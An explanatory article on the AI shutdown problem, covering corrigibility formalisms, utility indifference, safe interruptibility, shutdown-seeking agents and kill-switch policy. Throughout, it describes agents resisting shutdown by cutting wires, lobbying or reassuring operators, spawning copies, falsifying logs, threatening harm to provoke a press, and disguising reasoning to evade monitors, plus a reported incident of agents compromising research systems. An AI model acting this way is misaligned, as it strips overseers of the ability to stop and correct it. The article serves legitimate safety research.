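# Defining AI shutdown by a physical signal or authenticated channel instead of a human decision

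## What does it mean to tie shutdown to a signal instead of a person's decision?

Tying shutdown to a signal means that an AI system halts when a specified event occurs, such as a circuit closing or a message arriving with a code that only the holder of a secret could have produced. If shutdown instead depends on a person's decision, the system has to work out whether its operator wants it to stop. Detecting a closed circuit seems to require only reading a sensor. Some researchers consider this a large advantage, because a system that does not reason about people is poorly placed to deceive them.

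In July 2026, two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the bill, companies that build the most powerful AI systems would have to keep the technical means to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, when a company uses a vendor's software with AI built in, it is unclear whether the vendor or the company's own chief information officer would press such a button.

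Suppose that a company runs an AI research agent in a data centre. The agent is a program that plans experiments, writes and runs code, and starts other programs to help it. The control room has a stop button, and a stop passes through five links:

1. The operator decides that the agent should stop.
2. She presses the button.
3. The press changes the voltage on a wire.
4. A controller, a small computer that monitors the wire, sends a message over the network.
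5. The agent receives the message and stops.

The shutdown signal is the event that the designers intend the agent to treat as the command to stop, such as a change in voltage or a message. The signal path is everything between the operator's decision and the agent's response.

It matters which of the five links the rule names only when some of them occur without the others. The button may jam after the operator has decided to shut the agent down. A cleaner may lean on the button by accident. Damp in the cable may change the voltage when nobody has pressed the button, and a faulty controller may send the message without any change in voltage. A rule that names the message stops the agent in the last three cases but lets it continue when the button jams. A rule that names the operator's decision does the opposite in every case, provided that the agent can tell what she decided.

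Whichever signal is chosen, a person still has to decide when to send it. When the security company CrowdStrike launched a commercial kill switch for AI agents in November 2026, Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga told reporters that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He complained, in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, that people must first detect the harm and identify the right agent, both in time. Tying shutdown to a signal removes the operator from the agent's rule, but she still has to do all of that work.

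### Why an agent would have a reason to avoid the button

Most formal work on shutdown assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. Its designers give it a utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of p(o given a) × U(o), where p(o given a) is the probability that a leads to o. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

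Suppose the research agent's utility is the number of experiments it finishes this year. It will finish 100 if nobody interrupts it and 20 if the operator presses the button, and it estimates a one in four chance of a press. If it does nothing, it expects to finish 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80. Cutting the wire behind the button takes the time of one experiment and guarantees the other 99, so the agent cuts the wire. It does this without any survival instinct, and it would do the same if its utility were the number of patients treated or the amount of steel poured, because an agent that has been shut down achieves less of almost any goal.

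In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave this difficulty its standard form, the shutdown problem. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, despite the default incentive to resist. Shutdown is the crudest correction, which makes it convenient to study. They stress that their shutdown button is a toy model and that they do not expect to install one in real agents.

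The argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown has exceptions. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) describe a framework that counts non-existence as zero, in which an agent whose rewards are always negative prefers its world to end and may destroy itself once it is clever enough to find out how. They also report that the related argument, that agents will protect their goals from change, holds only for an agent that judges the future by its current goal and can predict how changes to itself would alter its later behaviour. Some common learning algorithms fail one of these conditions. Present-day agents built on language models have no explicit utility function, so the shutdown argument applies to them only as far as they behave like utility maximisers.

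An agent can also influence the people who decide when to send the signal, which is subtler than cutting a wire. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates this with an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 points until the public, after long deliberation, presses a button to end petrol production. After that, each petrol car loses it 2 points. An electric car always earns 1. In each time step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. Without lobbying, the press comes at the end of the sixth step. Holtman varied how far one act of lobbying could shift the date, and the agent lobbied for delay in all fifteen runs in which lobbying had any effect. It still responded correctly to the button, but it had already influenced the decision to press it. A rule that covers only what happens after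 the signal doesn't prevent that.

### Three ways to use the signal

Engineers could use the voltage change in the control room as a switch that cuts the power, a message the agent has learned to obey, or an event that the agent's goal is defined in terms of. These uses require very different things of the agent.

With a power cut, the button opens a breaker and the servers shut down regardless of what the agent is computing. The method needs nothing from the agent, so it suits weak systems well. Holtman observes that for a self-driving car, it is often enough to build in an emergency switch and make sure that nothing the car controls can damage the switch or keep people from it. OpenAI did something similar on 20 July 2026 after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. It switched off the container service on which it ran training and later restored it under restrictions,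 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The stop didn't need the agents' consent, but it worked only because OpenAI still controlled the service.

A capable agent may take that control away or make it irrelevant. Soares and colleagues explain that shutdown is a hard problem because an agent might disable the shutdown code, physically block the button, manipulate the programmers, or build new agents that have no button. Holtman draws the line at agents that can create or take over new actuators, meaning new ways of acting on the world, and he includes any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection. Everitt and colleagues add that even after the original is successfully shut down, its copies and helpers "may not get the message". If the research agent has started a copy of itself on a rented machine in another country,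 the breaker stops the servers in the building, but the copy keeps running.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine cutting the power as a last resort for the US government. It is the final step in a list of six escalating responses, after monitoring, revoking credentials, shutting down the model, closing the facility and cutting its network. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when their grid connection failed. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so the places where an escaped system could run are smaller, more numerous and harder to see. In the paper's example, the agent gives its owner falsified logs, and nobody learns for weeks that there is anything to stop. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent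 can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Much of their argument concerns courts and legal authority. An operator with a breaker in her own building would mostly avoid those obstacles, but copies and false logs would be just as much of a problem for her.

The trained response works on the fifth link. Developers expose the agent to many cases in which the stop message arrives and reward it for halting. This can reach further than a breaker, because a copy elsewhere may have the same habit and receive the same message. But the trained habit may fail in situations unlike the training cases. An agent that loses reward whenever somebody interrupts it may even learn to avoid interruptions. Everitt and colleagues describe variants of popular reinforcement learning algorithms, which train by reward, that were adjusted so that they do not learn this.

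The remaining use makes the signal part of the agent's goal. The agent pursues its normal goal, U_N, until the signal comes and its shutdown goal, U_S, afterwards. Because a goal shapes every choice, it could in principle also govern which helpers the agent builds and whether they stop too. For the same reason, the agent will take the signal into account before it comes. If the agent expects more value from one goal than the other, it has a reason to prevent the signal or to cause it. The best-known attempt to remove both reasons is utility indifference, an adjustment that makes the agent expect the same value whether or not the signal comes.

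Soares and colleagues argue against leaving the agent's goal unchanged and adding penalties for blocking the shutdown button or lying to the operator. They say a penalty gives the agent a reason to search for ways of influencing people that fall outside its makers' definition of deception, and that a program running such a search is dangerous even if its makers expect it to find nothing. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

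### The case for systems that do not model people

Holtman's factory agent could lobby because he had given it a perfect forecast of its world, including the people in it. Lobbying would be much harder for an agent that did not know how people make decisions. A large part of the appeal of defining shutdown by an event is the hope of doing without a human model, which is the system's internal representation of what people believe, want or will do.

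In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the general case for caution about AI systems that model humans. Their main worry is that such models make audits less reliable. Suppose a city wants a mass transit plan from an AI system and first tests the system on invented data, and the resulting plans look good. If the system has learned a great deal about transit and nothing about its judges, this is evidence that the plans are good. If it has also learned what its judges approve of, a plan may look good because it suits their blind spots. A shutdown button controlled by a person has the same problem. The operator decides whether to press it partly by reading the agent's reports, and an agent with an accurate model of her could write reports that keep her from pressing it, without tampering with the button's wiring.

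Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary bugs. If a bug reverses the sign of an objective, the system pursues the opposite of what its makers intended, which is worse when the objective encodes human preferences than when it concerns puzzles. In their view, a small design error could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them, and outsiders could put pressure on a system that cares about human values by threatening what people value. Two other concerns are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such a model mind crime. A system built to predict people might also develop parts that pursue their own aims, though Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk here is small.

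Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to say what a system ignorant of people would be useful for, since even a superhuman theorem prover does not obviously lead to a better future. They also acknowledge that tasks reflect the people who set them, as a transit system is designed for its passengers. Objectives written out in full tend to omit things that people care about, and nobody knows how to automate the filling of those gaps without modelling people. Modelling people may also improve performance. Kumar and Garrabrant do not call their arguments decisive. They advise developers to decide early whether to model people, because human modelling must be done very well if it is done at all.

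Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, had sketched a system of this kind in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks on request. The behaviourist version may model minds only through an approved set of simple models, much as behaviourist psychologists declined to discuss what went on inside people's heads. It could still be very good with materials and machines. Yudkowsky hoped the restriction would hinder several dangers at once, including deception of the programmers and runaway self-improvement. He also called it "a very severe restriction" and thought most of the corrigibility problem would still need solving.

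An agent that avoids modelling humans also looks difficult to build. Its designers would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, or to model anything that humans partly affect, such as the stop button. An agent that predicts when the button's voltage will change is, to some degree, predicting the operator. Yudkowsky allows for an exception under which the system might represent some of its programmers' intentions, in too little detail to manipulate them. He also notes that if human monitors instead approve each new subject of modelling, the agent could cause trouble by asking for a new one every second.

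Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied beneath the entry that the idea was too improbable to deserve attention yet. He doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the idea would make the problem much easier, since a system that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people has something deeply wrong with it that will probably show in other ways. His objection is strong against a plan to build machines ignorant of people. It is weaker against the narrower proposal to keep people out of the stopping rule, which an agent with a detailed model of humans could also follow. Developers of current research agents can adopt only the narrower proposal, because the language models inside them learn from human writing. That proposal also protects less, because an agent that stops on a voltage change but understands its operator well can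 still talk her out of pressing the button.

Holtman draws a corresponding distinction between two kinds of corrigibility. In the first, which he builds, authorised people correct the agent by a fixed act, such as pressing a button, and the agent need not learn why they did it. In the second, the agent's goal includes learning from human feedback, so later instructions can overrule earlier ones. The off-switch game is an example of the second kind, because the agent treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence of what the person prefers. Holtman worries that a learning agent gains by steering people towards amendments that make its score easier to raise, and that an amendment might even make it less willing to accept further ones. He proposes adding the button to a learning agent as an emergency stop in case the learning goes badly wrong. In the data centre, the agent could learn from the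 operator's comments on its reports while its stopping rule depended only on the voltage, so a mistake about her wishes would not change what counts as a command to stop.

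## Can an agent's goal mention a button without mentioning a person?

A goal that mentions a button but no person is easy to write down. In their 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues wrote one as a formula that refers only to the agent's actions and observations. It is much harder to choose the numbers in the formula so that the agent has no reason to cause or prevent the button press.

### A goal built from actions and observations

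In the 2015 model, the agent takes a first action, a1, makes one observation, o, and then takes a second action, a2. Soares and colleagues use Press to name the set of observations that count as the shutdown signal. For the research agent in the data centre, a1 might be its plan for the week's experiments, o a voltage reading from the wire behind the stop button, and a2 the choice between carrying on and shutting down. Press would then contain every reading above, say, 3 volts.

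The agent's combined goal, U, assigns a number to each complete sequence:

- U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if o is not in Press
- U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) if o is in Press

These two lines don't mention the operator, so the agent also shuts down if a cleaner or a lightning strike puts 3 volts on the wire. The agent in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) has to distinguish a person's action from a lightning strike, because it treats being switched off as evidence of what the person prefers.

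The agent's beliefs do involve people. To choose a1, it needs p(o; a1), the probability of each observation after each possible first action. In a control room, that probability depends on the operator.

Soares and colleagues list five requirements for U, which they call desiderata:

1. U must make the agent shut down if the button sends its signal.
2. U must not give the agent a reason to prevent a press.
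3. U must not give the agent a reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U must lead the agent to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent should pursue U_N.

They assume somebody has already written a good U_S, and admit that this is unrealistic. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it dropped control of the machinery at once. If it took everything down first, parts of the agent would have to keep running for hours or days.

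Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the third requirement, because an agent whose actions are about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. He also replaces the button with a shutdown request, so the definition again refers to a person. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly, so a sensible agent should take the risk more seriously after hearing one. An agent that respects human wishes will also distinguish between tampering with its button before a request and tampering with it afterwards.

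Thorstad's argument works for an agent that already gives weight to what people want. He thinks anyone who expects future agents to ignore emphatic human warnings has to defend that assumption. A designer who defines shutdown by a voltage is trying not to depend on whether agents will heed such warnings, but loses the information a human request would give the agent.

### How much should being shut down be worth?

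Suppose the research agent's normal work is worth 10 units if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent can resist, for instance by spending time on reassuring reports, which loses it 1 unit and lowers the chance of a press to 0.1. It can also provoke a press by behaving alarmingly, which loses it 1 unit and raises the chance to 0.9. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down and U_S gives it a fixed payoff, c.

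| First action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Resist | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

With a payoff c of 5, normal work is worth 7.5 and resisting is worth 8.6, so the agent resists. With a payoff of 12, normal work is worth 11 and provoking a press is worth 11.7, so the agent tries to get itself shut down. Resisting beats normal work when 8.1 + 0.1c > 5 + 0.5c, which means c < 7.75. Provoking a press beats normal work when 0.9 + 0.9c > 5 + 0.5c, which means c > 10.25. Between those values, the agent just works.

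Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that can make a press less likely by giving up some utility under U_N will do so if the payoff after a press is low enough. If it can make a press more likely this way, it will do so when that payoff is high enough. They warn that such behavior is not always manipulative. For example, an agent may take extra trouble to make its helpers obey shutdown commands, which may also reassure its programmers and so make a press less likely.

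The safe range shrinks as manipulation reduces the agent's payoff by less. If resisting and provoking reduce it by 0.1 units instead of 1, the range runs only from 9.775 to 10.025. If they don't reduce it at all, the only safe payoff is exactly 10, the most the agent could get if nobody pressed the button.

A shutdown payoff of 10 also stops being right when the value of the agent's work changes. Suppose the agent gets faster machines and its normal work becomes worth 20. If being shut down is still worth 10, working normally has an expected value of 15, while resisting has 18.1. If its experiments go badly and its normal work falls to 4, provoking a press has an expected value of 9.3, compared with 7 for working normally. The designers can't know in advance how well the agent's work will go, so they can't set the payoff once and leave it unchanged.

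### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the authors of the 2015 paper, proposed a payoff that adjusts itself. The designers add a correction, f(a1), to the shutdown goal, so that the agent receives U_S + f(a1) when the signal comes. They choose f so that, for every first action, the agent expects the same value with a press as without one:

E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1)

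Here E[U_N | no press; a1] means the expected value of U_N after action a1, counting only the cases in which no press occurs. Rearranging gives the correction:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

The first term compensates the agent for the work it would have done if the button weren't pressed, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second takes away whatever the agent expects to gain from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press either.

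With the payoff of 5 that made the agent resist, the correction is 10 − 5 = 5 for normal work and 9 − 5 = 4 for resisting or provoking. The agent therefore ends up with 10 for normal work and 9 for either of the other actions whether or not a press comes, so the chance of a press doesn't affect what each action is worth. With a payoff of 12, the corrections become −2, −3 and −3, and the totals are again 10, 9 and 9.

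The definition of f is not circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press and the agent's goal at that point includes f. The value of f depends only on the first action, so it adds the same amount to every possible second action and cannot change which of them is best. The designers can therefore work out the agent's behaviour after a press from U_S alone. For the same reason, the correction does not stop the agent from shutting down. If U_S gives 5 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on, and f adds 5 after normal work, the totals are 10 and 5, so the agent shuts down.

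Soares and colleagues prove that the corrected agent obeys the signal when it comes and will not give up anything merely to change the chance of a press. Before the signal, it behaves exactly like an agent that pursues U_N and believes that nobody will press the button. It meets the first requirement and, on one reading, the fifth, but it fails the fourth because it will not give up anything to make the helpers it builds obey the signal either.

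### The coin and the arm

The second and third requirements also fail, which is more surprising given that the agent will not give up anything to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues show this with an example in which the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can first build a small mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

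Under the correction, the value of any first action is its expected U_N in the cases without a press. If the agent watches, the coin is as likely to land heads as tails in those cases, so the value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the value is 1 × 10 = 10, and the agent therefore builds the arm. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent still gets 10, because the correction always matches its expected utility to that of the cases without a press.

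The arm does not affect the coin. It only removes the bad outcomes from the cases the agent averages over. The paper likens this to "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used in 1981 to criticise evidential decision theory. That theory ranks an action by how well things go in the cases where one takes it, even if the action does not cause them to go well.

The mistake is almost harmless with a coin and an arm, but the same reasoning makes a wild gamble look safe. If the agent has a one in a thousand chance of an enormous success and arranges for the button to be pressed whenever it fails, it values the gamble as highly as a certain success. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that the programmers press the button. The agent also has a reason to interfere with presses that follow good news.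 If the programmers would shut it down after an event that scores very highly under U_N, it gains by changing their minds beforehand.

Obvious fixes have similar problems. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an agent that always gives the cases without a press a weight of 0.75 and the cases with a press a weight of 0.25, whatever the real chance. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, the agent can resolve to press its button if and only if the asteroid hits, and it will then calculate the chance of an impact as 25%. It could also resolve to press the button if and only if its lottery ticket loses, and think that it had a 75% chance of winning. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, two AI researchers, suggested that the agent should treat the press as if it were set from outside and had no causes, so that linking the button to the asteroid would gain nothing. Arbital records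 a suspicion that such an agent would misbehave in other ways, because it would ignore real connections between the button and the rest of the world.

### Removing the lobbying from the car factory

Holtman found a correction that avoids much of this, using the simulated factory whose agent lobbied to delay the end of petrol production. Without a correction, the factory reached the end of its 25 steps with the button still unpressed in runs where one act of lobbying delayed the press by 1.5 time steps or more.

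He first tried to balance the rewards by hand, changing what the agent earned for each electric car after the press. One act of lobbying moved the press by 0.6 steps. The agent lobbied for a later press when an electric car earned 1.5 points and for an earlier one when it earned 2.5. At exactly 2 points, which is what a petrol car earned before the press, the agent stopped lobbying. But the designers would have to fix that number before they started the agent. If people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about the number.

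His correction is instead a single payment at the moment of the press:

f_c = V_N − V_S

V_N is the value the agent could expect from that moment on if it kept pursuing its normal goal, and V_S is the value it can expect under its new one. The press comes at the end of step 6, leaving 19 steps. Ignoring Holtman's discount on later rewards, ten petrol cars per step would have earned 19 × 20 = 380 points, and ten electric cars per step will earn 19 × 10 = 190. The payment is 190, which brings the agent's total for those steps to 380, as if no press had happened. The agent no longer gains anything by delaying the press, and each act of lobbying still reduces its output by one car. In the simulation, the corrected agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric cars at all five lobbying strengths that Holtman reports for it.

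Both terms of the new correction are calculated from the state of the world when the button is pressed. If the coin has already landed tails, V_N is the value of carrying on after tails. To test this, Holtman gave the agent a gamble that produced 20 cars if it won and none if it lost, with an arm that pressed the button after a loss. An agent with the 2015 correction took the gamble at every chance of winning that he tried, down to 0.3. An agent with the new correction refused at 0.3 and 0.4, was indifferent at 0.5, and accepted at 0.6 and 0.7, as it would if it considered only the odds.

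The new agent still violated the third requirement when it accepted the gamble, because it also built the arm. In the simulation, building the arm used no resources, and the agent could not gamble without it. Holtman expects an agent not to build the arm if doing so uses up resources and it can take the same gamble without one.

The correction depends on the agent losing something by touching the button. In another set of runs, Holtman let the agent press or disable its button directly and varied how many cars it made while doing so. The agent left the button alone when touching it lost 1% of that step's production, but pressed or disabled it when doing so gained 1%. The correction cancels the effect of the press on the agent's goal, but not any advantage that U_N itself gives to tampering. Designers therefore have to ensure that tampering lowers U_N, which he thinks is usually feasible.

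Holtman found a stranger failure when he could not finish a proof without assuming that the world behaves the same whichever goal is stored in the agent. Without this assumption, the agent can gain from building a device that reads its stored goal and sabotages electric car production if it finds the pure shutdown goal there. The real agent stores the combined goal, so the device never goes off. It would go off only in the imaginary case used to calculate V_S, where the agent stores the pure shutdown goal. This lowers V_S and raises the reward the agent receives when the button is pressed, so the agent lobbies for an earlier press to get the reward sooner. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. He removed it with a second version of the correction, in which the imaginary agent stores the same goal as the real one, so such a device has nothing to detect.

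Even a successful correction has a drawback. Like the corrected agent of 2015, Holtman's agent plans roughly as though the button will never be pressed, although it can predict the press exactly. In one run it stopped making cars in the sixth step to build a better petrol line, but the button was pressed at the end of that step, so it never used the line. Holtman also notes that an agent can meet every requirement on the list and still lobby for other reasons. The correction does not stop the agent from influencing people when U_N itself rewards that influence.

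### Scoring the agent as if it had refused

The more recent *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps the signal but drops the attempt to balance the two cases. It first lets the agent refuse, without penalty, any shutdown or change of goal that arrives through a designated channel, so the agent has no reason to spend effort on disabling buttons or deceiving operators. It then changes the goal so that each action earns the value the agent predicts it would have if the agent refused, plus a small bonus, δ, if the agent actually accepts.

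In the worked example, normal work earns 10 if the agent refuses the signal and 10 + δ if it accepts. Resisting earns 9 or 9 + δ, so the best choice is to work normally and accept the signal. The agent receives its score when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later scores, so it gains nothing by surviving to collect more.

The rule also appears to deal with the coin example. An agent that imagines itself refusing the press still gets nothing on tails, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching, and even a slight loss from building it makes watching the better choice. As in Holtman's factory, interference has to involve at least some loss for the agent, and Hudson advises designers to build the channel so that it does.

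Here, a signal counts if it came through a designated channel, regardless of what the sender believed or wanted. Hudson claims that the method meets the first, second, third and fifth of the 2015 requirements, and the fourth with an extension, and that it applies to nearly any goal. The off-switch game works only for an agent that is already trying to do what a person wants, and nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will do so.

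In Hudson's experiments in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments made of tiles, agents trained in the standard way avoided shutdown, while agents trained with the transformed goals did not. Adding a version of these goals to language models' prompts sharply reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. This result is weaker evidence for the theory, because a prompt gives a model instructions without replacing whatever goals its training produced. The design is also risky, because if training fails to instil the new goal, the developers will have given an agent with the old goal a way to refuse them without losing anything by it.

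*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards, no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a broad class of problems. In these problems, the agent can shut down and earn zero from then on, or take an action that permanently replaces its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. The theorem does not rule out success in a particular environment, and Holtman proves his results only for worlds that neither force the agent to abandon its goal nor reward it for doing so. The theorem also assumes that the agent gives some weight to future rewards, which Hudson's transformed agent does not.

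A goal can even leave out the button. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent may prefer finishing nine experiments in a week to finishing eight, but it has no preference between being shut down on Tuesday and on Friday. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins in gridworlds. The agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either.

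Thorstad objects that the agent wastes opportunities because it picks at random between a long run and a short one, even when the long run offers a thousand times as many coins. He calls the lost performance a safety tax and adds that Cullen and colleagues know about the problem. Hudson worries that an agent of this kind will plan for a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as though survival were guaranteed.

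### Making shutdown the goal

All of these designs try to keep the agent from wanting the signal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) instead proposes giving the agent shutdown as its only final goal. People would then put obstacles between the agent and its shutdown, and remove them in return for useful work.

Suppose developers worry that an agent might learn to hack. They give it the goal of pressing a shutdown button, and they lock the button in a safe that the agent can open on its own only by cracking cryptographic codes. They offer to open the safe once the agent has completed its tasks. An agent that cannot hack does the tasks, while one that learns to hack opens the safe and shuts itself down, which also shows the developers that it has acquired the ability. Goldstein and Robinson call this a tripwire.

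The goal does not need to describe a person. One proposal is to define shutdown as the agent's use of computing power falling below a threshold. Its proponents argue that this goal is far easier to specify than human flourishing, and that it should be easier to train than the exact balance that utility indifference needs. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips may keep using resources to check that it has made them, while an agent that has shut down cannot keep checking.

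An agent whose goal is to press a button can behave differently from one whose goal is to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an agent rewarded for pressing a button may come to value the pressing itself. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could press it and stay on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related error in learning. An agent that comes to treat steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

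Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests a variant in which the agent's primary goal is to be shut down and its secondary goal is the useful task, which it pursues if it fails to get itself shut down. Conitzer stresses that the route to shutdown matters too, because an agent could shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first release other powerful systems to make sure it stays off.

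The main objection goes back to Soares and colleagues. An agent that wants the button pressed but cannot reach it has a reason to make people press it. Since a stop button exists to halt an agent that is behaving badly, the obvious way to get it pressed is to behave badly, and the quickest may be to do harm or threaten to. The research agent could corrupt a colleague's data, or announce that it will, until the operator presses the button.

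Goldstein and Robinson accept that the incentive exists and treat it as a problem in designing the obstacles. If an agent meant to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, the developers switch it off and build the next version so that it does better by working than by misbehaving. One way is a slow shutdown, which leaves the agent on but with too little computing power for further manipulation. If people notice an agent trying to seize power to secure its shutdown, they can also let it shut down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that a critic would have to show that effective obstacles are impossible to design, though they accept that this may be true for a superintelligent agent.

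This reply is convincing when the first failure is a batch of unpleasant pictures, but less so when it is an attack on a hospital, because the developers learn from the attack only after the damage is done. The safe protects people from an agent with hacking skills only if the agent finds it easier to open the safe than to frighten the operator, and the developers have to judge this correctly for every dangerous ability the agent might acquire. Giving in to every threat would reduce the harm, but an agent that learns threats work has little reason to do its tasks.

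Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development, to test the process for building advanced systems, and then deploying agents with other goals. Users would not have to deal with agents that try to get themselves switched off, but Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the deployed agents would have no tripwire.

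## Must the agent still predict the person who presses the button?

An agent whose goal doesn't mention the operator still predicts her behavior. In the earlier example, the chance of a press ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 depending on what the research agent did, only because the operator reacts to what she sees. An agent that has learned these probabilities has a small model of a human, even if its designers never gave it the concept of a person.

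The agent can forecast some shutdown signals without predicting the operator. If damp in the cable triggers the signal one day in a hundred whatever the agent does, the agent can learn that figure but has no use for it. The agent can influence the operator because its forecasts differ between actions. To make those forecasts more accurate, it has to learn more about her, such as which graphs worry her and how late in the evening she reads reports. An agent that compares actions by their expected results would ordinarily have reason to learn this, because a press changes the results.

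A capable agent will probably learn what makes a press more or less likely, whether or not anyone wants it to. Most designs therefore let the agent learn what it can, but aim to keep the chance of a press from affecting its choices.

### Interruptions that the agent does not learn from

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn unintended behavior from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, an operator shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator wanted it to fetch boxes. If the robot could reach the stop button, it might learn to disable the button instead.

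Their first step is to move the interruption out of the agent's environment and into the agent. When the signal arrives, a built-in rule temporarily replaces the agent's policy, its usual way of choosing actions, with an interruption policy such as standing still. The probability that the agent takes action a becomes

θ × I × π_INT(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a)

Here π is the usual policy and π_INT the interruption policy. I is 1 if the signal has arrived and 0 if it has not, and θ is the probability that the built-in rule then takes over. Orseau and Armstrong stress that I and θ both describe what happens inside the agent after a press, or after the agent receives "a special digitally signed message". Neither measures how likely a person is to press the button, so the rule does not require the agent to predict the operator.

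The agent must also not learn from the interruptions, and whether it does depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, estimate how much reward will follow each action in each situation. Q-learning updates its estimates as though the agent will take the best available action next. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, including any that an interruption forces, so the agent learns to avoid places where people interrupt it.

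Suppose an agent can walk back and forth between two rooms for a reward of 1 per step, or stay in the first room for 0.9 per step, and each step of delay halves the weight of a reward. Walking is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If an interruption in the second room makes the agent forfeit its reward for that step at least half the time, walking is worth at most 1.75. An agent that counts the interruptions then never enters the second room, while a safely interruptible agent keeps entering it. Orseau and Armstrong give Sarsa this property with a small change, which is to update its estimates after an interruption with an action the agent would have chosen itself. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, summarises the general idea as updating the agent as if it had received the reward it expected.

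The proofs for these algorithms require the agent to try every action in every situation repeatedly, which constant interruptions would prevent. So the built-in rule has to ignore the button occasionally, especially early in training. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow sets θ, the probability of obeying a press, to 1 − c/√n on the nth visit to a situation, where c is at most 1. With c at 1, the agent ignores one press in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but leaves the agent fewer uninterrupted visits to learn from. Ignoring some presses is tolerable for a robot in a simulator, but much less so for a machine whose first serious mistake could be impossible to recover from.

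A safely interruptible agent also behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it doesn't prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of a robot that its owners switch off every night at 2 a.m. and that should finish or secure its work beforehand. They suspect that this case needs a completely different solution. The agent would need only a clock to prepare for a nightly stop. To prepare for an unscheduled one, it would have to predict when the operator is likely to press the button, and their method was designed to make that prediction unnecessary.

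### Planning in a world that the designers have altered

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) applies a similar idea to agents that plan with a model of the world. The system uses machine learning to construct a second model that deliberately differs from the real world. It finds the best action in that second world and performs it in the real one. Holtman uses the method to design an emergency stop button and an interlock that halts the agent before it can improve itself at a runaway pace.

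The designers might have the research agent plan in a world where the button's wire is disconnected, though the wire still works in the real data centre. In the planning world a press changes nothing, so the agent gains nothing by lowering the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, and writing reassuring reports only wastes its time.

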